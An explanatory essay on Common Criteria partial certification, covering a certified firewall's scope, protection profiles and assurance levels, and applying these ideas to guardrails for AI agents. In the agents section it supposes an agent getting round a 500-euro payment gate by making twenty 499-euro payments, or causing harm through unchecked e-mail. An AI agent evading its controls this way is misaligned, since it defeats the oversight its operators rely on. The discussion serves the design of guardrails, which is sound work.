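# Certifying one safety or security function of a product, and what this could mean for AI guardrails

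## What does it mean to certify one function of a product?

A security certificate is a public statement, issued after an independent examination, that a product meets written requirements. Partial certificates cover only one function or part of a product, such as the traffic filter of a firewall or the cryptographic co-processor of a chip. In information technology, the main international standard for these certificates is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which government agencies from twelve countries helped to write.

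### A certified firewall

A firewall sits at the edge of a trusted network and filters the traffic that crosses it by a set of rules. That is roughly how *PP-Module for Stateful Traffic Filter Firewalls* (2026) defines it. ND iTC, an international technical community for network devices, published that document, which sets out the current requirements for such firewalls. Palo Alto Networks, an American vendor, sells a family of firewalls that all run one operating system, PAN-OS. In September 2024 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, accepted a laboratory's finding that 35 hardware models and five virtual ones met the requirements claimed for them. The company's *PAN OS 11.2 Security Target* (2024) sets out the claims, and NIAP's *Validation Report for Palo Alto Networks PA-400 Series* (2024) describes how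 the laboratory checked them.

The claims fall into eleven groups. Most are about how the firewall protects itself. It must log security events, authenticate administrators, verify its updates, and protect stored passwords and keys. The other claims are about how it handles traffic. It must allow or block connections by address, port and network zone, maintain encrypted tunnels to other sites, and run an intrusion prevention system, which compares traffic with the signatures of known attacks and looks for anomalies.

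A separate table lists what the laboratory did not examine, including URL filtering, file blocking and data loss prevention (which stops confidential material from leaving the network). It also lists the policies for decrypting TLS and SSH, two protocols that encrypt web and administrative traffic. The evaluated setup forbids a few of the listed items, such as administration over unencrypted Telnet. Customers may turn on most of the others, but Palo Alto Networks concedes that their correct operation is then "vendor assertion".

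Of the excluded functions, decryption probably matters most in practice. An intrusion prevention system cannot inspect an encrypted session unless something decrypts it first. An administrator who wants the examined function to catch attacks hidden in encrypted traffic therefore also has to rely on a decryption function that was not examined.

A quick reader could easily miss what the evaluation excludes. The product description in the security target describes the firewall as detecting phishing and malicious URLs, but the table that puts URL filtering out of scope comes sixteen pages later. The last row of that table states that any extra functions mentioned in the document are included only for completeness.

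### The terms of an evaluation

The target of evaluation is everything inside the boundary of the examination. Common Criteria (2022), the standard's current edition, allows it to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, as long as nobody misrepresents the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. The firewall's physical boundary encloses the entire appliance with all its software, but its logical boundary encloses only the eleven groups of functions. The URL filter is therefore not one of the certified functions, although it runs on the same operating system as they do, inside an appliance that carries a certificate.

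The security target states what the vendor claims about a specific product, under which assumptions and within which boundary. Vendors rarely need to write one from scratch, because a protection profile supplies a reusable set of threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product. Palo Alto Networks combined a base profile for network devices with add-on modules for firewalls, virtual private network gateways and intrusion prevention. The base profile alone would not have suited a firewall, because it covers the protection of the device and its administration, and expressly leaves it to the modules to cover the traffic passing through the device.

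The requirements themselves come in two sorts. A functional requirement states what the security function must do. In this firewall, for instance, the filter must work through its rules in order and apply the first one that matches. An assurance requirement states what evidence somebody must produce and examine to show that the function does so. Eight assurance requirements applied here, among them a basic functional specification, user guidance, independent testing and a survey of known vulnerabilities. None of the eight obliged Palo Alto Networks to show the laboratory its source code. (The Common Criteria also offers seven graded packages of assurance requirements, the evaluation assurance levels or EALs.)

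A certificate applies to the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings that the laboratory examined. For the firewall, this was PAN-OS 11.1.4 in a special operating mode that permits only approved cryptography and enforces self-tests. The laboratory tested three of the 35 hardware models, plus one type of server for the virtual versions, reasoning that the models differ in speed but share the same security functions. NIAP makes an exception to the exact-version rule for the vendor's security patches. It encourages customers to install them and, until a set date, still counts a patched device as being in its evaluated configuration.

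Everything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment, and the evaluation makes assumptions about that environment without testing them. For the firewall, it assumes that the administrators are competent and honest, that nobody can tamper with the hardware, that somebody installs updates regularly, and that all the relevant traffic has to pass through the device. NIAP reports that the appliances do not rely on the environment for any supporting security functionality, but the security target describes a program on a separate PC that tells the firewall which user is behind which network address. The firewall relies on this program when it enforces rules about users.

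A vendor could in principle leave out of its security target whatever it expected to fail, but the American scheme has a rule against this. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, an explanation by a testing laboratory, interprets NIAP's policy to mean that a vendor must claim every profile and module that applies to the product's core functions. The network device profile also forbids vendors to add requirements of their own, so Palo Alto Networks could not have included a requirement for its URL filter in this security target. What the certificate covers therefore depends heavily on which profiles already exist.

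### Who does what

The vendor starts the process by writing the security target, then hires and pays an accredited commercial laboratory. In this case, Leidos, an American contractor, ran the laboratory. Its staff installed the firewall by following the vendor's guidance, as a customer would, and tested it between March and July 2024. They marked each unit of work as pass, fail or inconclusive, and told the vendor what to resolve when a unit did not pass. NIAP adds a product to its public list only once every unit has passed, so buyers learn little about how many attempts that took.

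A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to be lenient with them, so the national scheme oversees its work. NIAP assigned five validators from two outside research organisations, the Aerospace Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They monitored the laboratory, advised it on technical questions and reviewed its reports. Nothing in NIAP's account of their work suggests that they repeated the tests. NIAP also states that its report is neither a US government endorsement of the product nor a warranty. This appears to be standard wording, since NIAP's *Cisco Secure Firewall Threat Defense Virtual 7.4 with FMC/FMCv Validation Report* (2025) includes it for a different vendor and laboratory.

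The buyer still has to make sure the assumptions about the environment hold and decide whether the evaluated functions are the ones that matter. Large buyers can also influence what is evaluated. The US National Security Agency keeps a list of commercial products from which its customers assemble systems for classified information. According to NSA's *CSfC Components List*, the agency can insist that an evaluation include requirements that the protection profile leaves optional. Palo Alto Networks adopted the agency's selections for gateways in its security target. Most buyers lack this leverage and have to accept the certificate as it is.

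### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who hears that a firewall "is certified" could take this to mean that

- the function is implemented as specified;
- the specification is adequate to the danger; or
- the whole product is safe.

The Common Criteria standard distinguishes between whether security controls are correct and whether they are sufficient. Controls are correct if they work as claimed, and sufficient if working as claimed would counter the threats.

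The firewall's certificate chiefly addresses correct implementation. A tester can write two conflicting rules, send a packet that matches both, and see whether the device applies the one that comes first. But the certificate supports the claim of correct implementation only to a certain depth. The laboratory searched public vulnerability databases and formed hypotheses about likely flaws. It concluded that an attacker with "basic" attack potential could not exploit any remaining vulnerability, but it did not examine the case of a patient, well-funded attacker. Attack potential is a points score covering the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. NIAP adds that the evaluation did not look specifically for vulnerabilities that were less than obvious.

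Evaluators check adequacy more narrowly. A security target must contain an argument that the functional requirements, together with the assumptions about the environment, counter the threats it lists. The evaluators examine that argument, but they do not investigate which threats the buyer faces. The firewall's security target takes its threats by reference from the profiles. The firewall module it claims conformance to dates from June 2020, and the current version appeared in March 2026. If attackers developed new techniques between those dates, the product can conform fully to a list of threats that omits them.

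Other testers measure adequacy more directly. *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, from Inside Cybersecurity, reports that the nonprofit CyberRatings tested seven firewalls against 3,326 exploits and a large collection of malware. CyberRatings found weaknesses in how widely used products handled evasions, which disguise an attack in transit so that the detection engine never recognises it. These results do not refute a Common Criteria certificate, because CyberRatings measured how many attacks got through, while a Common Criteria laboratory checks whether the device meets its stated requirements. A buyer worried about intrusions would reasonably want both kinds of test.

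The certificate does not support the claim that the whole product is safe. NIAP's validators write that everything outside the stated requirements needs separate assessment and that "no further conclusions can be drawn about its effectiveness". Unexamined features such as the URL filter may work badly, and a fault in one could conceivably let an attacker into the device on which the examined functions run.

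### How function and assurance came apart

A partial certificate is only possible if what a product does is assessed separately from how well somebody has checked it. Early computer security certification combined the two. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, was published in 1983 and revised in 1985. It graded systems on a single scale from D up to A1, and most steps up the scale required both more functions and more evidence. A C2 system had to control access to files, hold individual users accountable and keep an audit log. A B1 system also had to attach labels such as "secret" to data and enforce them. Only the last step, from B3 to A1, added evidence without adding functions, by requiring a formally specified and verified design.

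The scale suited its purpose, buying operating systems for classified information, but little else. A narrow device that had no use for secrecy labels could not earn a high grade, however carefully it was built.

In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom split the scale into separate assessments of function and assurance with the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC). Under ITSEC, a sponsor stated in a security target which functions the product offered, choosing from model sets or writing its own. Evaluators separately graded their confidence that the functions were correct, from E1 to E6. The first version of the Common Criteria, which merged the North American and European approaches in 1996, kept this separation, and the standard still has one part for functional requirements and another for assurance requirements. Laboratories could now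 examine almost any security function to almost any depth, but buyers could no longer tell from a grade alone what a product did, and a trivial function could receive a high grade.

### Agents and guardrails

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It may read files, send messages, run code or make payments. A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks or restricts the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are policy gates, which allow or block actions according to explicit rules. Others are learned filters, which use their own trained model to make decisions and therefore have an error rate.

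Certifying the guardrail is attractive because certifying the model would be so hard. A Common Criteria-style evaluation needs a statement of what the function must do, precise enough to test. Nobody writes such a statement for the full behaviour of a language model, which results from training, and developers replace their models every few months. But a laboratory could test a policy gate requirement such as "No payment above 500 euros without a person's approval" in much the same way as a firewall rule, whatever model sits behind the gate.

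The three claims are distinct here, as they are for the firewall. The gate may always enforce its limit, but the limit may still be the wrong rule, since an agent could make twenty payments of 499 euros. The agent may also do its damage by e-mail, which a payment gate does not check. The firewall's assumption that all relevant traffic passes through the device applies to the gate as well, since it can stop only the actions routed through it.

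Vendors are already adding functions of this sort to certified products, but outside the certified part. In July 2026 NIAP's evaluation scheme, CCEVS, extended the firewall's certificate to PAN-OS 11.2.10-h9, based on the vendor's analysis of its changes, its regression tests and a new search for known vulnerabilities. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Palo Alto Networks PA-400 Series* (2026) lists 44 new features and rates the impact of each as minor. One is "Local Deep Learning for Advanced Threat Prevention", which, judging by its name, is a learned filter for attacks. CCEVS records it as a usability improvement that does not affect the evaluated security functions. Another feature, for securing customers' own AI models, is outside the target of evaluation because it belongs to the vendor's separate management product.

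## How does a protection profile turn a threat into a testable requirement?

A protection profile starts with what could go wrong, which it defines as a security problem. It then divides the solution between the product and its environment, and restates the product's share in standardised language as requirements that a laboratory can test. At each stage, it must also explain why the solution answers the problem.

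### From the problem to the requirements

Under the Common Criteria, a security problem consists of threats, organisational policies and assumptions. A threat is a harmful action that an agent takes against an asset. The agent may be a hacker, a careless user, a computer process or an accident. An organisational policy is a rule that the product or its operator has to follow, such as archiving audit logs every seven days, an example from *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022). Assumptions describe the environment, for instance that the product stands in a secure room. They may not cover the product's own behaviour, because the evaluation is supposed to check that.

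Evaluators take this problem as given. According to a note in the Common Criteria, the usefulness of their results therefore depends strongly on how well the profile defines it.

The protection profile next lists security objectives, which describe the intended solution in ordinary language. Some objectives apply to the product, such as keeping files confidential on their way to a server, and others apply to its environment, such as training users.

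Functional requirements then restate the product's objectives in a fixed vocabulary, which forces authors to be precise and lets buyers compare products. The standard has a catalogue of components for this purpose, many of them template sentences with gaps. An assignment is a gap for a value, such as the number of failed logins that triggers a lockout. A selection is a gap with a list of permitted options. Authors can also make a component stricter, which is called refinement, or use it several times, for example once for each encryption algorithm. They may leave gaps in a profile for vendors to fill, but a security target may not contain any. Some selections add further requirements, so a vendor that selects the IPsec protocol to protect a connection may also have to meet a separate set of requirements for that protocol.

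The rationale links all of this together. Every threat needs at least one objective that addresses it, and every objective must address at least one threat, policy or assumption. The same rules apply between the product's objectives and its functional requirements. NIAP's *Protection Profile for QQQQ* (2024), a template that the American scheme has filled with dummy text, breaks both rules. Its rationale relies on an objective for protected communications that is missing from its list of objectives, and the list includes an objective for accountability that addresses no threat. Evaluators of a real profile should catch such mistakes.

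Even if every threat is linked to a security objective, the objectives may not be sufficient, so the protection profile must also include an argument that achieving them would counter each threat. Under the Common Criteria, countering a threat can mean removing it, but also making an attack harder or limiting the damage, for example with backups.

### A firewall requirement from end to end

The current firewall module (ND-iTC, 2026) lists four threats. One of them, T.NETWORK_ACCESS, is that an attacker connects to a server inside the protected network from a location, or through a port, that should not have access to it. (A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine.) The threat also covers malicious services outside the network that people inside should not be able to reach.

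The module contains no written objective for the firewall because ND-iTC uses Direct Rationale, a permitted shortcut that maps threats directly to functional requirements. Such an objective might read, "The firewall shall pass only connections that its administrator has allowed."

The main requirement that answers the threat is FFW_RUL_EXT.1, "Stateful Traffic Filtering". "Stateful" means that the firewall remembers which connections it has already allowed and does not check each of their later packets against its rules. The requirement has ten numbered elements, and two of them matter most for this threat. Element 9 has no gaps to fill: "The TSF shall deny packet flow if a matching rule is not identified." (TSF stands for the security functionality of the target of evaluation.)

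Element 5 sets out the exception for connections that the firewall remembers, and here the vendor has choices to make. Suppose a vendor's firewall remembers connections for TCP and UDP, the protocols that carry most application traffic, but not for ICMP, which carries error messages and pings. In close paraphrase, with the vendor's selections in italics, the core of the completed element would be:

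- The firewall shall accept a packet without consulting its rules if the packet matches a session that it has already allowed, for TCP, UDP and *no other protocols*.
- For TCP, it shall match packets by source and destination address, source and destination port, sequence number and flags. For UDP, it shall match them by addresses and ports.
- It shall remove a session from its memory upon *session inactivity timeout* and *completion of the expected information flow*.

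The tests are in a companion document, ND-iTC (2026), which prescribes activities for each element. For element 9, the tester shows that the firewall can both permit and deny packets based on each attribute that a rule can use, such as an address or a port. The tester also sends a packet that matches no rule and checks that the firewall drops it.

For element 5, the tester opens a TCP session and then alters the identifying attributes one at a time to check that the firewall does not accept the altered packets as part of the session. The tester then closes the session and, within one second, sends a packet that would have belonged to it. The firewall must check this packet against its rules. The tester repeats this after letting a session time out, and runs all of these tests for both IPv4 and IPv6.

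Because the vendor selected "no other protocols", ND-iTC forbids the tester to run the ICMP tests. Two firewalls can therefore hold certificates against the same module after passing somewhat different tests. Buyers have to look up the selections in each firewall's security target to find out whether the tests differed.

A product that fails one evaluation activity fails the whole evaluation, unless the certification body agrees to modify or waive that activity. An evaluator who wants to fail a product that has passed every activity must justify specifically why the activities were not enough. The people who write the activities therefore largely decide what the requirement means in practice.

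Some requirements are tested more rigorously than others, and the certificate doesn't show the difference. ND-iTC requires a firewall to keep enforcing its filtering rules while it starts up, when a component fails, and when traffic overwhelms it. Testers check the first case by sending traffic to the firewall while it boots. For component failures and overload, ND-iTC requires them only to verify that the vendor's description explains how the firewall keeps enforcing its rules.

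Even if a laboratory tests a firewall thoroughly and it passes every test, part of the threat may remain because the specification only partly addresses it. ND-iTC concedes that blocking outside services by port is of rather limited use, because a server can offer the same service on a different port. It considers filtering by application more reliable, but the module has no requirement for it. The written rationale does not discuss this gap. It is one sentence naming the relevant requirements, and one of those, for protocols that open additional ports as they run, is optional.

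### Requirements that the catalogue lacks

The "EXT" in FFW_RUL_EXT.1 marks it as an extended component, meaning that ND-iTC defined the requirement itself instead of taking it from the Common Criteria catalogue. The Common Criteria allows this when the catalogue cannot express an objective, or can do so only with great difficulty. The catalogue has eleven classes of functional requirements, on subjects such as audit, cryptography and privacy, and none of those that Sun and colleagues list is specific to firewalls. FFW_RUL_EXT.1 belongs to a new class, FFW.

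An extended component must resemble those in the catalogue in style and level of detail, and whoever writes it must state which other requirements it depends on. It must be clear, unambiguous and "evaluable", meaning that someone can systematically show whether a product meets it. A component that meets these conditions has the same standing as any other.

Protection profiles routinely define extended components. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2026) covers software that runs several operating systems at once on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. It defines 31 families of extended components, including one for keeping virtual machines separate and one for controlling the calls they can make to the software that manages them.

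The catalogue therefore does little to limit which functions somebody can certify. The need for each requirement to be evaluable limits them much more. "The filter shall block harmful content" would not be evaluable until somebody had defined harmful content precisely enough for two laboratories to reach the same verdict. Any profile for AI guardrails would have to solve this problem.

### Demonstrable, strict and exact conformance

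A security target can conform to a profile in one of three ways, and the profile specifies which. For example, a vendor's firewall might also have a URL filter that the profile does not mention.

Demonstrable conformance is the loosest type. The vendor may word its requirements differently from the profile or solve the problem another way, as long as it can argue that the result is at least as restrictive. This type suits problems with several reasonable solutions.

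Under strict conformance, the vendor adopts the profile's threats, objectives and requirements, but may add its own. It could therefore add a threat from malicious websites and a requirement for the URL filter.

Under exact conformance, the vendor copies the profile's content, fills in the gaps and adds only options that the profile offers. So the URL filter has to be left out, as it was for Palo Alto Networks. A vendor may omit some options even if its product has the relevant function, but must claim others whenever the product has it.

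Under the Common Criteria, a product that misses one mandatory requirement of a protection profile does not conform to it at all, so a profile that requires too much could end up with no vendor able to claim conformance.

NIAP requires exact conformance, and its template for new profiles includes the sentence "An ST [security target] must claim exact conformance to this PP [protection profile]." According to the Common Criteria, exact conformance is for authors who want to keep out threats and requirements they have not considered. It probably appeals to NIAP because NIAP's profiles prescribe test activities for individual requirements. A vendor's own requirement would have no agreed test, and laboratories might differ in how thoroughly they tested it. Exact conformance also stops vendors from adding easy requirements to pad their security targets. The drawback is that a vendor with a useful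 new function has to wait until somebody writes requirements for it.

### Adding one function to a base profile

Modules keep exact conformance manageable by removing the need for a separate profile for every combination of functions. A module contains the threats and requirements for a feature that only some products of a given type have, such as the firewall function of some network devices.

ND-iTC built its firewall module on version 4.0 of the base profile for network devices. The module adds four threats and three mandatory requirements: the firewall must filter traffic, let administrators configure the filter's rules, and clear old packet data from memory so that it cannot leak into new packets. The module also adds events that the firewall must be able to log. It adds no assumptions or policies and takes its assurance requirements from the base profile. The base profile assumes that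 a network device does not protect the traffic passing through it. With the module, that assumption applies only to traffic that the filter has let through.

To claim a module, a vendor must claim a PP-Configuration, which combines a base profile with one or more modules. The Common Criteria calls the evaluation of a module alone "meaningless", since the module relies on its base for everything else. Module writers must show that their module does not contradict its base. Where conformance is exact, writers also control what others may combine with their work. Two profiles can appear in the same security target only if each lists the other as allowed. ND-iTC keeps such a list for the previous version of its firewall module. The list permits no packages, but it does permit modules for internet telephony and wireless intrusion detection, among others.

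A package is a named set of requirements that authors can reuse in different profiles. It can contain functional requirements or assurance requirements, but not both. Functional packages often cover a protocol, such as TLS, which encrypts web traffic. The evaluation assurance levels are examples of assurance packages. Unlike a module, a package does not need a particular base.

Modules are optional. In 2026, NIAP removed them from its virtualization profile, which now treats servers and personal computers as two use cases in one document.

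### Drawing the boundary

A profile also defines what belongs to the target of evaluation, and it can set that boundary too widely or too narrowly.

If NIAP had drawn its virtualization profile's boundary around the entire computer, evaluators would have had to examine a general-purpose operating system to certify the separation of virtual machines. The Common Criteria gives cost as one reason for leaving some security controls unexamined. A wide boundary also restricts customers, because the vendor's guidance has to rule out every setting inside it that could break a requirement. The current edition of the standard eases the problem somewhat by letting authors require closer examination of one part, such as key storage, than of the rest.

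A boundary that is too narrow leaves out parts that the certified function depends on. NIAP accepts some of this risk for virtualization products. Many of them run on top of an ordinary operating system, and NIAP puts that system's general-purpose components, including its device drivers, outside the boundary even if they support virtualization. A flaw in a driver could conceivably let one virtual machine interfere with another, and the certificate would still be accurate.

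NIAP warns, in a passage headed "Scope of Certification", that a successful evaluation does not mean that the host operating system or the hardware has also been successfully evaluated, "no matter how tightly integrated with the VS" (virtualization system). NIAP's template also requires vendors to make clear to administrators which security functions the evaluation covers. These warnings help only people who read them, but they stop a vendor from claiming that the profile supports a broader reading.

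The boundary between product and platform is less clear than the warning suggests. For some of the functions that NIAP requires, the product may either supply the function itself or rely on the platform beneath it, and the laboratory runs the same tests either way. The laboratory can therefore test part of a platform that remains uncertified.

The same software can also be inside or outside the boundary depending on what it is for. NIAP's example is a virtual machine that encrypts data. Its software is outside the boundary if it only protects the privacy of customers' workloads, but inside if the system needs it to keep virtual machines apart. It seems right for any partial certificate to start from the function and include whatever that function cannot work without.

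Even a sensible boundary is of little use if the author assigns the difficult work to the environment. Suppose a vendor lists malicious packets as a threat, then sets an objective for the environment that only harmless packets shall reach the firewall. The threat is countered on paper, but the firewall has nothing left to filter. The logic of the Common Criteria does not prevent this by itself, because it establishes only that the threats are countered *if* the product meets its requirements and the environment achieves its objectives.

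Several rules make it harder to use assumptions to avoid dealing with a threat. Evaluators can object to assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. Under strict conformance, a vendor may have the product do a task that the profile assigned to the environment, but may not add an assumption that excuses the product from countering a threat. Exact conformance bars vendors from adding any assumptions.

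However, the conformance rules bind only vendors that claim a profile. A vendor that writes its security target from scratch has much more freedom to decide what the environment must do. If a vendor cannot obtain the evidence needed to evaluate a third-party component, the standard also directs it to place that component in the environment and state as an objective that the component works as intended. This is practical, but it means that evaluators may accept an important component without checking it.

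Testers can check whether a function is inside the evaluated product's boundary. Some firewalls, for instance, reject conflicting rules. ND-iTC tells testers to verify that this mechanism is in the firewall itself and not in its environment. If a separate management program rejected the rules first, an administrator would see the same result, but the evaluated product would not have produced it.

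## What does an assurance level measure?

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how much evidence a vendor had to produce about a product's claimed functions and how thoroughly evaluators examined it. It does not measure whether those functions are the right ones or how often they will fail. The safety integrity levels used for industrial safety equipment come closer to estimating how often a function will fail.

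### From EAL1 to EAL7

Apart from the checks on the security target itself, five classes of assurance requirement matter for a product:

- Development requirements cover the vendor's descriptions of the product, from its interfaces down to its source code.
- Guidance requirements cover the manuals for installing and running it securely.
- Life-cycle requirements cover how the vendor tracks versions, protects its development sites and delivers the product.
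- Test requirements cover the vendor's own tests and those of the evaluators.
- Vulnerability assessment covers the search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

Each class contains increasingly strict requirements, and an EAL is a fixed selection from them. The table shows what each EAL in Common Criteria (2022) adds to the one below. Its last column gives the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) and the attacker that the product must resist.

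| Level | Main additions | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic interface description, guidance, independent tests, search for publicly known flaws | AVA_VAN.1, basic |
| EAL2 | Basic design, vendor's test results (which evaluators check by sample), search for flaws in the design documents | AVA_VAN.2, basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, security controls on development | AVA_VAN.2, basic |
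| EAL4 | Complete interface description, modular design, access to source code | AVA_VAN.3, enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions, well-structured internals | AVA_VAN.4, moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies, simpler and layered design | AVA_VAN.5, high |
| EAL7 | Formal high-level design, independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | AVA_VAN.5, high |

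A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a state diagram. A formal one uses mathematics in which people can prove things about the design. (The table follows the 2022 edition. A newer one exists, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).)

The steps between levels are uneven. A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the vendor's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level that a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product, and EAL7 is practical only for narrow functions that suit formal analysis. The assumed attacker is the same at EAL2 and EAL3, and again at EAL6 and EAL7, so a buyer worried about stronger attackers gains little from either step.

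Vendors can add requirements to a level but cannot remove any. They usually mark an addition with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". None of the seven levels includes a procedure for fixing flaws that people report later, and vendors often add one.

Two products at the same level may have been examined for different functions. Suppose two firewalls both hold EAL4, but one vendor claimed the traffic filter and the other claimed only the administrator login and the audit log. Evaluators examined both sets of claims equally thoroughly, yet the second certificate provides no evidence about filtering. Different levels are just as hard to compare. Vendors of data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, report EAL7, while Microsoft had several versions of Windows evaluated at EAL4. A data diode can be analysed formally largely because it does far less than an operating system. Comparing levels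 makes sense only after checking that both security targets cover the functions the buyer needs.

### Testing one function

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes how evaluators test products, drawing on experience at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The account is unusually concrete, but it reflects one evaluator's work, and Patel makes no claim about how common each problem is.

A firewall may send its logs to a server over an encrypted connection. The server proves its identity with a digital certificate (a signed file, unrelated to the certificate that a product earns). An intermediate authority signed that file, and a higher authority vouches for the intermediate one. The firewall must refuse to connect if any link in this chain is invalid.

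The evaluator first reads the interface specification, which must describe the firewall's security interfaces precisely enough to compare them with the security target. Vendors sometimes assemble this document from datasheets, and it then explains what the product is for but not what its interfaces do. The evaluator next sets up the firewall by following the vendor's guide, and may have to factory-reset it if the guide is wrong.

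To run the test, the evaluator would normally confirm that the firewall accepts a valid chain, then invalidate the intermediate authority's file, change nothing else and have the firewall try to connect again. The firewall fails the test if it connects the second time.

If the firewall refuses a broken chain, the evaluator still has to establish why. Its clock might have been wrong, and it might accept the same chain once somebody corrects the clock. In Patel's account, a device that rejects a broken chain with an unrelated error has not passed. Testing a payment gate for an AI agent would require the same care. If the gate blocks a payment of 600 euros because the account number is malformed, the tester has learned nothing about whether it enforces its 500-euro limit.

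Most security functions are meant to prevent something, so evaluators spend much of their time attempting what should be prevented. A correct refusal is harder to document than a success. A recording of network traffic shows that a connection succeeded, but if a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted channel, the recording shows only encrypted data and a closed connection. The evidence of why the connection closed then comes partly from the evaluator's notes.

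Some forbidden events are also hard to cause. A vendor may promise that a device will stop working if its source of random numbers degrades, but an evaluator may have no way to degrade it from outside. The vendor then supplies a special test build, which differs slightly from the product on sale. Evaluators also tend to test requirements one at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only when two features interact. Patel concludes that evaluations give the most assurance about whatever was easiest to test.

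### Searching for vulnerabilities

Functional tests check whether a function works as described, while vulnerability analysis checks whether an attacker can still defeat it. Common Criteria's handbook for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), describes a repeating process in which evaluators look for potential weaknesses, estimate how much effort an attack would take, and try the attacks that seem feasible.

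The handbook suggests looking for five kinds of problem. An attacker may bypass a function, tamper with it, attack it directly (for instance by guessing passwords), or monitor it for leaked information. Users may also misconfigure it because the guidance is poor. One way to bypass a function is to change the circumstances between a check and the action it permits.

The search becomes more demanding with each level:

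- At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses.
- At AVA_VAN.2, they also look for flaws in the design documents, without a set method.
- At AVA_VAN.3, they follow up on anything that worried them during the rest of the evaluation, such as a needlessly complex interface. They are also expected to know the academic research.
- At AVA_VAN.4, they plan the search in advance and apply it to all the development evidence.
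- At AVA_VAN.5, they also plan the search, but have to assume a more capable attacker.

To decide whether an attack counts against the product, evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and exploit the weakness | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
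| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke types: 9 |

The total determines which levels the product can still pass if the attack works:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product can still pass |
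|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | All five |

The handbook says these numbers are "not mathematically proven", and national schemes can adjust them for particular technologies. Evaluators may choose values between those in the table. They also have to consider combinations of weaknesses, because one can make another easier to exploit. The table has no separate row for motivation, although the handbook counts it as part of attack potential.

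### Rating a simple attack

In the handbook's worked example, users log in at unguarded terminals with a number of four to six digits. The number may not repeat a digit or contain a run such as 3456.

In the worst case, a user chooses only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 sequences of four different digits. Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets its count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average, the attacker needs to try half of the numbers, or 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours.

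This earns one point for time because it takes more than a day but less than a week. A layman can do it with standard equipment and public knowledge, so those three factors add no points. The handbook describes access to the terminals as easy, which adds one point and brings the total to 2.

The printed total is 1, which would be right if access were unlimited. A strict evaluator could arrive at 5, because "easy" access means less than a day and this attack takes longer. The handbook also describes the result as below basic, although its own table starts basic at zero. The verdict is the same in each case, because a product with any total up to 9 fails at every level.

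Now suppose the vendor requires six digits. By the same arithmetic, there are 151,190 possible numbers, and the average attack takes about 52 days of continuous guessing, which scores 7 points for time. If an attacker can stand at the terminal unobserved for as long as necessary, the total is 7 and the product fails again. If guards make access for that long difficult, the window of opportunity adds 10 points, and the product could pass AVA_VAN.3 with a total of 17. The login mechanism is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on an assumption about how well the building is guarded.

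### What "resists attackers of basic potential" means

A product that passes AVA_VAN.1 or 2 is supposed to withstand every attack worth nine points or fewer. If an attack worth ten points succeeds, the product may still keep its certificate. Ten points is not much. When public knowledge is enough and access is unlimited, an attack is worth ten points if it takes an expert with specialised equipment less than a day, or someone proficient but not expert six weeks with ordinary equipment.

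A known weakness does not prevent certification if only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit it. The handbook calls this a residual vulnerability. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test weaknesses that they judge to be beyond the assumed attacker's ability.

There may also be easy attacks that nobody found. Evaluators can follow a script to test a stated requirement, but as Patel points out, nobody can write one for finding an unknown flaw. How deeply evaluators search depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time. The laboratory also has an incentive to keep the search short because it depends on vendors' fees.

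Evaluators can also miss publicly known flaws. They search vulnerability databases by name, so they will probably miss a known flaw in an outdated software library if nobody told them the product contains that library. At the two lowest levels, they are not expected to know specific conference papers or theses. At every level, weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself are out of scope, but evaluators check that the vendor implemented the algorithm correctly.

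The results also become outdated quickly. The Swedish scheme recommends searching public databases again if 30 days or more have passed since the last search when the laboratory's final report clears review. After certification, someone may publish a tool that automates an attack. What took an expert a month might then take a layman an afternoon, and the attack's score would fall from ten to zero.

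The claim means that competent people looked for a limited time, under stated assumptions about the environment, and found no working attack rated at nine points or fewer. This is useful evidence, especially against careless mistakes and known flaws, but it is much weaker than a claim that no such attack exists. Whether products at higher levels have fewer flaws is a separate, empirical question.

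### Levels or prescribed tests?

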